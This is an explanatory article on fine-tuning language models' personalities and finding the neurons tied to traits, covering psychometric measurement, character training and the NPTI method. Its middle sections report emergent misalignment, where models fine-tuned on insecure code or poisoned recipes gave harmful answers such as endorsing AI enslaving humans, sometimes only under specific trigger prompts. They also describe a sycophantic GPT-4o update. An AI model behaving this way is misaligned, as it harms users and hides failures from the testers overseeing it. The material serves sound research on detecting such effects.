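# Fine-tuning a language model's personality and locating the neurons that control its traits

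## What is a trait in a language model, and where could it be stored?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of text. The result, a base model, continues a text in whatever voice the text already has, so it has no settled character. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples or preferences, until most of its replies sound like one character, usually a polite and helpful assistant. Fine-tuning can also make a model more outgoing, more anxious or more prone to flattery.

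This further training changes numbers throughout the network and leaves no record of which ones produce the anxiety or the flattery. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, try to find the parts responsible, and some report finding individual neurons that control a trait. To search, they need a measurable trait and a list of the parts of the network where it might be stored.

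### What counts as a trait

A trait is a tendency that appears across many of a model's replies. For example, a model counts as extraverted if its answers to a wide range of questions lean towards company, talk and excitement. Most of the research uses the Big Five traits from psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other chatbot habits also count as traits. A persona is the whole character that a model presents, made up of many traits.

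A language model can have a trait in this sense without having an inner life. For this reason, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, call the personality they measure "synthetic". Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, use "personality" for patterns in questionnaire answers and say they don't mean it in the human sense. Calling a model neurotic in this sense means that it produces worried text.

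### How researchers measure a trait

The easiest way to measure a language model's traits is to give it a questionnaire made for people. Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two of them, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Each item is a statement, such as "I am the life of the party", and the prompt asks for a rating on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible rating as the next token, rather than having it write out a reply. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They also put short biographies before the items and varied the instructions, for 1,250 administrations in all. The larger and fine-tuned models answered more consistently.

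Consistency does not show that the answers concern the trait, however. A respondent who leans towards "agree" whatever the statement will also look consistent, at least on a questionnaire where agreement always counts the same way. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two with a simple model of an answer:

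$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's lean towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for items where agreement indicates neuroticism, such as "I worry about things", and −1 for items where agreement indicates the opposite, such as "I keep my cool". Suppose a model sits at the midpoint of 3 on neuroticism but leans upward by one point, so it answers 4 to both statements. It would score as rather neurotic on a questionnaire made only of items like the first, and as rather calm on one made only of items like the second.

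Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between 56 models to this lean, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The bias was weaker in proprietary models but still present. It may help explain why published profiles disagree. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that modern models score low on neuroticism, while Fedorinina and colleagues, who gave 22 models 11 inventories in Russian, found high neuroticism in almost all of them. The two sets of results also differ in language, models and instruments, so the lean is not the only possible explanation. Meyer and colleagues' figures also describe differences between models as their developers released them. A model deliberately trained to be anxious might change enough on the trait itself for a balanced questionnaire to detect the difference.

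Even then, the answers might not match what the model does elsewhere. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models and found that Big Five answers barely predicted risk-taking, sycophancy or honesty in separate tasks, even within the same conversation. Within the same conversation, questions about the specific behaviour predicted it much better, with an average correlation of 0.40. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new items about typical chatbot habits, in case the human vocabulary was the problem, but found an average correlation of only 0.09 between a model's self-description and human ratings of its replies. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, scored slightly below average for guardedness on its own answers but nearly two standard deviations above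 average in the human ratings.

Much of the research on model internals therefore studies open-ended replies. The researcher gives the model a situation (would it rather join a group fitness class or exercise alone, and why?) and has a second language model, the judge, score the answer. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025) used questions from their own collection, PersonalityBench, and had ChatGPT score each reply from 1 to 5 for the trait, and separately for fluency. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, with opposite poles of a trait at the ends and neutral at 50. These scores estimate how a reply comes across, which is all that the definition of a trait above requires.

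A judge model's scores can track a surface feature instead of the trait. In Contreras's data, judges' scores for verbosity (which he defines by disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers) correlated at 0.87 with word count, while human ratings correlated with it at 0.44. Other validation studies report much better results, but they tested contrasts wide enough for people and models to agree on easily. In *PERSONA* (2026), judge scores correlated at about 0.91 with those of human experts over 200 replies chosen to span the whole range of trait expression. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge on pairs of replies, one of which the judge had scored below 20 and the other above 70. Contreras compared the ordinary behaviour of different models, where the differences are subtler, and agreement between judges and people averaged 0.51. A judge is probably reliable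 for telling a strongly extraverted reply from a withdrawn one, and less so for detecting small shifts.

The remaining check is human ranking. For each of 200 questions, Deng and colleagues asked five people to rank the replies from five methods by how strongly they expressed the intended trait. This is slow, and people disagree. Any two evaluators put between 65% and 87% of reply pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

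### One token's path through a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. LLaMA-3-8B, the open Meta model that Deng and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has 32 layers.

Take the last word of "I skipped the party", and suppose for simplicity that it is a single token. The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for it. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), slightly simplified and without the normalisation steps, they are:

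$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between tokens. It is divided into separate units called heads, 32 per layer in LLaMA-3-8B. Each head compares the current token with itself and the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and uses those weights to copy transformed information from them into the current token's stream. For example, a head can add to the stream at "party" the information that the speaker skipped it.

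The feed-forward layer (FFN) then works on each token by itself. In LLaMA and many other recent models it has a gated form:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\sigma(xW_1) \odot (xW_3)\big)\,W_2$$

In this formula, $x$ is the stream after attention. $W_1$ and $W_3$ are matrices of learned weights that each turn the stream's 4,096 numbers into 14,336, and $W_2$ turns 14,336 numbers back into 4,096. $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, typically $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero.

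The neurons are easier to see if one writes the same formula as a sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{14{,}336} \sigma(x \cdot w_{1,i})\,(x \cdot w_{3,i})\;w_{2,i}$$

Each term belongs to one neuron. The vector $w_{1,i}$, a column of $W_1$, is the pattern that neuron $i$ responds to, and Deng and colleagues define the neuron's activation as $\sigma(x \cdot w_{1,i})$. The layer multiplies this activation by $x \cdot w_{3,i}$, scales $w_{2,i}$, a row of $W_2$, by the product, and adds the result to the residual stream.

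Suppose the match with the pattern is 2 and the second number is 0.5. The activation is then about 1.76, and the layer adds 0.88 times the row to the stream. If the match is −2 instead, the activation is about −0.24 and the layer adds −0.12 times the row. The second number can also be negative, and then a strongly active neuron makes the layer subtract a multiple of the row. The activation alone therefore does not determine the neuron's effect on the output, and some researchers use "activation" to mean the activation multiplied by the second number.

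LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752 neurons, and 1,024 attention heads. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A trait has to work through this loop. Whatever produces extraversion must shift the probabilities repeatedly over a reply of perhaps a few hundred tokens, and must produce the same manner of answering on unrelated subjects.

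### Four candidate carriers

The smallest place a trait could be stored is a single neuron, one of the 458,752 terms above. A neuron is easy to find and change, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

A direction is a vector in activation space, most often in the residual stream, along which a property of the text or of the model's behaviour varies. It can use all 4,096 numbers at once, so no single number has to mean anything on its own.

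A learned feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to express a vector of activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Zhang and colleagues report that the dictionary is usually 16 to 128 times the width of the model's vector, which for LLaMA-3-8B would mean between about 65,000 and 524,000 features. People can often match a feature to a named concept.

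An attention head might carry a trait by moving information, for example from a description of the persona at the start of the conversation to the position where the model predicts the next token.

These candidates overlap. The row $w_{2,i}$ that a neuron writes is a direction in the residual stream, and so is a feature of an autoencoder trained on that stream. An attention head can also write along a direction that a neuron in a later layer reads. Evidence for one candidate is therefore not, by itself, evidence against another.

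### Training, prompting and steering

Only the weights store anything between conversations. Activations exist only while the model processes a text. Some methods of giving a model a trait change the weights, while others change the activations.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with replies in the desired manner and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those replies more probable. Preference training also adjusts the weights, but it uses comparisons between replies. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI did both for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company first trained a model on chat sessions written by people. It then had 40 contractors rank different replies and used reinforcement learning to make the model produce more of what they ranked highly. A later method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use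 reinforcement learning and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, and many personality experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so together they contain few numbers. Deng and colleagues used a rank of 8, which means that $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. For a matrix as large as $W_1$, which has nearly 59 million weights, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 147,000 numbers, or a quarter of one per cent as many. The resulting model can behave very differently even though its original weights are unchanged. LoRA is still a form of fine-tuning, because the addition works as part of the weights and applies in every conversation.

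Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. A developer writes "You are an extraverted person" at the start of the conversation, often in a system prompt that the user does not see. The model's activations change because they depend on the preceding text. The effect depends on those words staying in the model's context and on how the model interprets them.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. For example, a researcher can add a vector to the residual stream at some layer or raise the values of selected neurons. Unlike fine-tuning and prompting, steering requires the researcher to first choose which vector or neurons to use.

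## What does fine-tuning for personality leave unexplained?

A developer who fine-tunes a model doesn't choose which weights to change, and doesn't need to know which ones carry the new personality. This works well enough for commercial chatbots. But the developer may not know what else the model learned from fine-tuning, and in some experiments researchers were surprised by what they found.

### How developers train a character

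The first chatbots of this kind had little character. In late 2021, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Understanding AI points out that these criteria don't specify whether it should sound robotic, sarcastic or like something else.

With Claude 3, Anthropic added a fine-tuning stage to fill this gap. *Claude’s Character* (Anthropic, 2024) describes this stage, called character training. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude generated messages a person might send that relate to a trait, such as questions about values. With the traits in its prompt, Claude then wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used these rankings to train a preference model, a network that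 predicts which of two replies would rank higher. In Constitutional AI, the earlier method that Anthropic adapted here, the preference model's scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

No person ranks replies in this process, but people wrote the traits. Anthropic describes adjusting the traits as hands-on work, in which researchers closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour. They judged a trait by the replies it led to.

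In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert describes later developments. Late in 2025, Claude models began to describe a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from one model. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the models on the document. Its current constitution, from January 2026, is also a long prose text about Claude's values and nature. OpenAI instead publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave after training. Lambert notes that outsiders can't check how much effort a company puts into making its models follow such a document, and that there was little public research on character training by mid-2026.

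*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert worked on, is the main exception. It released a complete recipe with code, data and trained models. It gave 11 personas, including a humorous, a poetic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one, to three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The recipe starts from a constitution of about ten statements, which the researchers write by hand. The humorous persona's constitution, for instance, includes a willingness to tease the user gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. This is the teacher. The student, the small model in training, answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Each prompt now has a preferred reply $y^+$ from the teacher and a rejected reply $y^-$ from the student, and the researchers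 train the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The method's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $p$ is the probability the student now assigns to a reply, $p_0$ is the probability it assigned before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start $p$ equals $p_0$, so $m$ is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the teacher's reply 100 times as probable as before and the student's old reply one hundredth as probable, $m$ rises to about 9.2 and the loss falls to about 0.34.

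After this stage, the student writes further training data about itself. It answers ten reflective prompts a thousand times each (one asks the student for a long encyclopaedia-style biography of itself) and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts.

The resulting characters are hard to override. In one test, the original model wrote a first reply in its usual voice, and the trained model then answered "Tell me more". A classifier predicted the intended persona from that second reply, scoring 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, where 1 is perfect. For models that had gone through only the preference stage, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. Maiya and colleagues speculate that the self-written texts used in the extra stage add nuances that the constitution leaves out, but they did not establish why that stage helps.

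Training also changed traits that nobody had asked to change. The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and a judge model inferred which it had picked. Across 25,000 such choices, the models moved towards the traits in the constitution and away from their opposites, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. With the loving persona, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits also became more alike, and their average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and using human raters would remove this circularity. If the result holds, a short list of statements shifts a model's whole trait profile, in directions that happen to be sensible here.

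### What "black box" means here

A fine-tuned model is only partly a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. Anyone can download the models from *Open Character Training*, read every weight, and record every activation while they run. Only the developer can do this with a closed model such as GPT-4o. Even with this access, we lack an account of what each weight and activation contributes to the model's behaviour.

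Training doesn't determine how the model computes its outputs. The loss above depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to pieces of text, and so do the two smaller terms that Maiya and colleagues added to it for stability. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on the training data therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

A toy model with two weights is enough to show why this matters. Let $a_1$ be 1 if a reply is warm and 0 if it is cold, and let $a_2$ be 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The model scores each possible reply as

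$$y = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$$

and is more likely to produce replies with higher scores. A trainer who wants a warm model collects some kind replies and adjusts the weights until each of them scores 2. It so happens that every one of these replies also agrees with the user. Both signals then equal 1 throughout the training data, the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and any two weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly.

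| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Warm and agreeing (training data) | Warm but disagreeing | Cold but agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model with weights (0, 2) flatters the user. It seemed warm in training only because the warm replies were also agreeable, and it favours a cold reply that endorses the user's mistake over a kind one that corrects it. No measurement on the training data can distinguish it from the model the trainer wanted.

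The starting weights determine which of these models the trainer gets. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ are always equal in the training data, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays constant. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while training from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0) and training from (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). In a real model, earlier training sets the starting weights. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes something similar on a large scale, where human-like behaviour seems to be the default in AI assistants, more than something developers have to instil.

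The trainer can repair the toy model with one more example, a warm reply that corrects the user and should still score 2. Only the weights (2, 0) fit both kinds of example. But the trainer must first notice that warmth and agreement always occurred together. Reading the weights would also reveal the flatterer at once, because the two signals have known meanings. A real model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and they aren't labeled.

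### Warmth and agreement in real models

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real chatbot conversations and rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs.

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models, with error rates 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 4.9 points higher on trivia, and 7.4 points higher on average across four tests. When the user's message included a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), the gap grew to 11 points, and it grew a little more when the user also expressed an emotion.

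Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for Llama-8B on one of them, and they refused harmful requests about as often. To see whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so the damage came with training for warmth rather than with fine-tuning in general.

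The experiment does not show how warmth and agreement are connected inside the models. A single internal part might produce both, or the rewritten replies might have contained more agreement than the researchers intended. When Ibrahim and colleagues told two of the original models to be warm in a system prompt, errors also rose, though by less and not as consistently. This suggests that earlier training had already created some of the connection.

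### Emergent misalignment

Someone training a model to be warm might suspect that it could also start to flatter users. But the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's traits unexpectedly comes from experiments in which researchers weren't trying to train any trait.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026; preprint February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no warning or comment. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as intended. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers call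 this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled many answers to each. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, scored every answer for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

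Betley and colleagues used three comparisons to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code for similar tasks did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but without the same broad change. The researchers concluded that the intent implied by the replies matters more than their content. The same flawed code is malicious if someone slips it into a stranger's program, but not if they write it for a teacher.

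A second dataset consisted only of number sequences. To make it, the researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences, and then deleted the instruction. The continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on this dataset also made it misaligned, most of all when a question had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the evil instruction had almost no such effect. Betley and colleagues report that other groups produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

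Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model without the safety training that commercial models receive, also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. This is evidence against the theory that safety training causes the problem because a model that learns to be good also learns what bad looks like. The base model became misaligned at a higher rate than its chat version, but the comparison is shaky because the base model answered everything with code, which makes it hard to tell broadly malicious answers from merely insecure ones.

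Later work has confirmed the effect but made it look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions had been picked because they gave interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and compared how models trained on secure and insecure code completed them. In response to the betrayal opening, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship when trained on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

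The effect replicated in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of two training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters (weights). Studies that used bad advice found the effect in much smaller models, so insecure code seems to be a comparatively weak trigger.

The wording and layout of the training data also matter a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the training prompts but not their content reduced misalignment in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared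 when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the replies.

These findings weaken the claim that narrow bad training reliably corrupts a model, but they don't make training much easier, because trainers now have to consider prompt format and reply length as well as content. Some of the variation may come from the model's starting point, as in the toy model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer each one afterwards. Other researchers have traced part of the effect to particular directions and features inside the models.

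### Is it enough to test behaviour?

A practical developer might reply that the remedy is more testing, and that none of this requires looking inside the model. On this view, a trait is a tendency in a model's replies, users see only the replies, and people discovered every surprise described above by reading replies.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide some of the best evidence for it. They saved copies of each model during training and tested every copy for the coding skill and for misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy already had at least 90% of the skill and no detectable misalignment. They found these safe copies from outputs alone. Betley and colleagues, who studied a different model, had doubted that stopping early would work, because the model's coding kept improving after the misalignment had begun. Behavioural tests can settle this disagreement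 too, for each model separately.

Internal measurements can also mislead. Rao and colleagues compared a model's replies with changes in its weights that earlier researchers had proposed as signs of emergent misalignment, and found that these changes did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. An internal test of a trait therefore needs to be validated against the model's behaviour.

Behavioural tests are good at catching failures that testers thought to look for and that occur with ordinary prompts. Taking more samples lets them detect rarer failures. If a model gives 100 acceptable answers to each of eight questions, its failure rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%. This estimate doesn't apply to other questions or to traits the judge wasn't scoring.

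OpenAI ran into the second problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

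One can read this as a failure to test for the right thing, and OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release tests. Better testing also helps when a test is too coarse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) replaced the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and used 3,202 test items instead of a handful. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its original on questions outside the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed widely in what they did wrong, so a developer who saw only that rate could not have known which problem to fix.

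Adding more tests helps less when the bad behaviour appears only in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so there was no general decline to raise suspicion.

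They obtained larger gaps by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard tests. The rate was 25% when the system prompt instructed it to answer as a Python string, and some misalignment appeared under that prompt with only 5% insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that misalignment requires at least 75% insecure code, but these results suggest that this threshold holds only for the kind of prompt used to measure it.

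Prompts that resemble the training data also changed the result of one of the original comparisons. Models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for had seemed unharmed, which was the main evidence that misalignment depends on implied intent. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 trained on this kind of data, using questions presented as material for a class, as in the training examples, and 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, and models trained on secure code stayed close to zero under the same prompt. Intent may still be part of the explanation, since an innocent reason for the insecure code does remove the misalignment from ordinary conversation, but it does not explain all of the training's effects.

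These results still come from testing behaviour, and the right prompt exposed the problem every time. The researchers knew which prompt to try because they had put the poison in the fish recipes themselves. A company that trains on millions of texts from many sources has no such list of cues and can't test every context in which a user might write. In the toy model, we can identify the flatterer from its weights, (0, 2), without knowing which prompt would expose it. Doing the same for a real model depends on finding the parts that carry the trait.

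## How are the neurons tied to a trait found and changed?

One way to find the neurons tied to a trait is to have the same model play two opposite characters and look for neurons that behave differently between them. Deng and colleagues did this for the Big Five traits with a method called Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction (NPTI), which lists the neurons for a trait and then changes their values to steer the model. Later researchers use NPTI as a baseline.

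### PersonalityBench

The search needs questions that an introvert and an extravert would answer differently. "What do you usually do at the weekend?" may get similar answers from both. To get questions that separate them better, Deng and colleagues gave ChatGPT a behaviour from the IPIP-NEO questionnaire, such as making friends easily, and an everyday topic, such as travel, and had it write a situation involving a difficult choice. ChatGPT also wrote short descriptions of people at each end of a trait, such as "You are an extraverted person who thrives in social settings".

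The resulting collection, PersonalityBench, has 180,000 questions for finding neurons, or about 36,000 per trait. A separate test set has about 90 questions per trait, based on SocialIQA, an existing dataset about social situations. Five students checked a sample of the questions. For each trait, a majority agreed that 90–99% of these questions would separate people with opposite personalities.

ChatGPT also scored the replies, so both the search and the test depend on how it characterizes extraversion. Only the human rankings are independent of its scores.

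### Counting active tokens

The model answers the questions under descriptions from both ends of the trait. For each neuron, the researchers count the share of generated tokens on which its activation is above zero:

$$\text{Pr}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\sigma(x_j \cdot w_{1,i}) > 0\big], \qquad \delta_i = \text{Pr}_i^{+} - \text{Pr}_i^{-}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_j$ is the vector entering the feed-forward layer at token $j$, and the bracket is 1 when the activation is positive and 0 otherwise. $\text{Pr}_i^{+}$ is the share of tokens with a positive activation in the extraverted replies, and $\text{Pr}_i^{-}$ is the same share in the introverted ones. Neurons with $\delta_i$ above 10 percentage points go on the extraversion list, and those below −10 points go on the introversion list.

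Suppose a neuron is active on 62% of the tokens in extraverted replies and 48% of those in introverted replies. The difference is 14 points, so the neuron goes on the extraversion list. If the shares were 55% and 48%, the difference would be only 7 points and the neuron would go on neither list.

Even the selected neuron is active on almost half of the introverted tokens, so it does not turn on only when the model is outgoing. Some real neurons separate the two characters better. Deng and colleagues plotted the values of neuron 12,975 in layer 15, which is on the list for agreeableness. Most of its values were above zero when the model played an agreeable person and below zero when it played a disagreeable one.

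The count records only whether the activation is positive. A neuron that is always active, but much more strongly in extraverted replies, has a $\delta_i$ of zero, so NPTI misses it.

### Boosting one list and silencing the other

To make the model more extraverted, NPTI raises the neurons on the extraversion list and shuts off those on the introversion list. If $a$ is a neuron's activation on some token, its new value is

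$$a' = \begin{cases} a + \gamma \cdot a_{95} \cdot f(\delta) & \text{extraversion list} \\ \min(0, a) & \text{introversion list} \\ a & \text{all other neurons} \end{cases} \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(|\delta| - 0.15)}}$$

The number $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's activation, the value it stayed below on 95% of tokens. This scales the push to the neuron's normal range. The constant $\gamma$ sets the overall strength and is usually 1.4 for LLaMA-3-8B. The weight $f$ makes the push larger for neurons that distinguish the two characters more clearly.

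For the neuron in the example, $\delta$ is 0.14 and the weight $f$ is about 0.48. If its 95th percentile is 0.5, NPTI adds $1.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.48$, or about 0.33, to its activation on every token. An activation of −0.1 becomes 0.23, and an activation of 0.5, already high for this neuron, becomes 0.83. A neuron with a $\delta$ of 0.30 would have a weight of 0.82, so the amount added would be almost twice as large relative to its 95th percentile. To make the model introverted, NPTI swaps the roles of the two lists.

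Deng and colleagues tested the weight by removing it. Trait scores hardly changed, but the text became less fluent for most traits, which suggests that changing neurons with small differences harms fluency more than it strengthens the trait. Increasing $\gamma$ or lowering the 10-point threshold made the trait stronger and the text worse. The researchers chose the $\gamma$ that gave the strongest trait while keeping the text about as fluent as a prompted model's, and set the threshold where fluency levelled off. This compromise between trait strength and fluency determined the number of neurons on the list, around 20,000 per trait by their count.

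### NPTI compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The tests on LLaMA-3-8B add up two judge scores, each out of 5, for how extraverted the model sounds when made extraverted and how introverted it sounds when made introverted. The maximum total is 10, and the minimum in practice is about 6. If the intervention has no effect, the model gives the same replies both times, and if the judge rates them $s$ for extraversion, it rates them $6 - s$ for introversion. A total of 8 is therefore only halfway from no effect to the maximum.

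| Method | Average trait score | Average fluency | Average human rank (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 9.61 | 9.84 | 2.37 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 | 2.27 |
| Detailed description in the prompt | 9.43 | 9.92 | 2.32 |
| One adjective in the prompt | 8.39 | 9.94 | 2.79 |
| Shifting selected attention heads | 6.93 | 9.94 | 3.40 |

NPTI comes close to fine-tuning, but so does a detailed one-paragraph prompt, which needs no access to the model's neurons. NPTI's advantage over the prompt is that its scores varied less from reply to reply (a variance of 0.49 compared with 0.83). The averages also hide large differences between traits. NPTI did best on neuroticism, with 9.92 compared with 9.42 for fine-tuning, and worst on openness, with 8.50 compared with 9.66. The five human judges agreed with this pattern, but the top three methods are so close in their overall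 ranking that I wouldn't read much into the order.

On other models, NPTI's results against prompting were mixed. It beat both kinds of prompt on all five traits with Qwen2.5-7B, on three with Mistral-7B and on two with Gemma-2-9B. It also saves little time compared with fine-tuning. Searching for one trait's neurons took 0.11 seconds per question, or a little over an hour for 36,000 questions on a single graphics processor, while LoRA training took 0.26 seconds per question. NPTI gives developers more flexibility, because they can adjust a trait's strength afterwards by changing one number.

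Two other groups have since compared NPTI with fine-tuning on their own tests. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, wrote 90 new questions per trait across 30 topics. NPTI scored 9.09, the detailed prompt 9.10 and fine-tuning 9.27, which is close to the original result.

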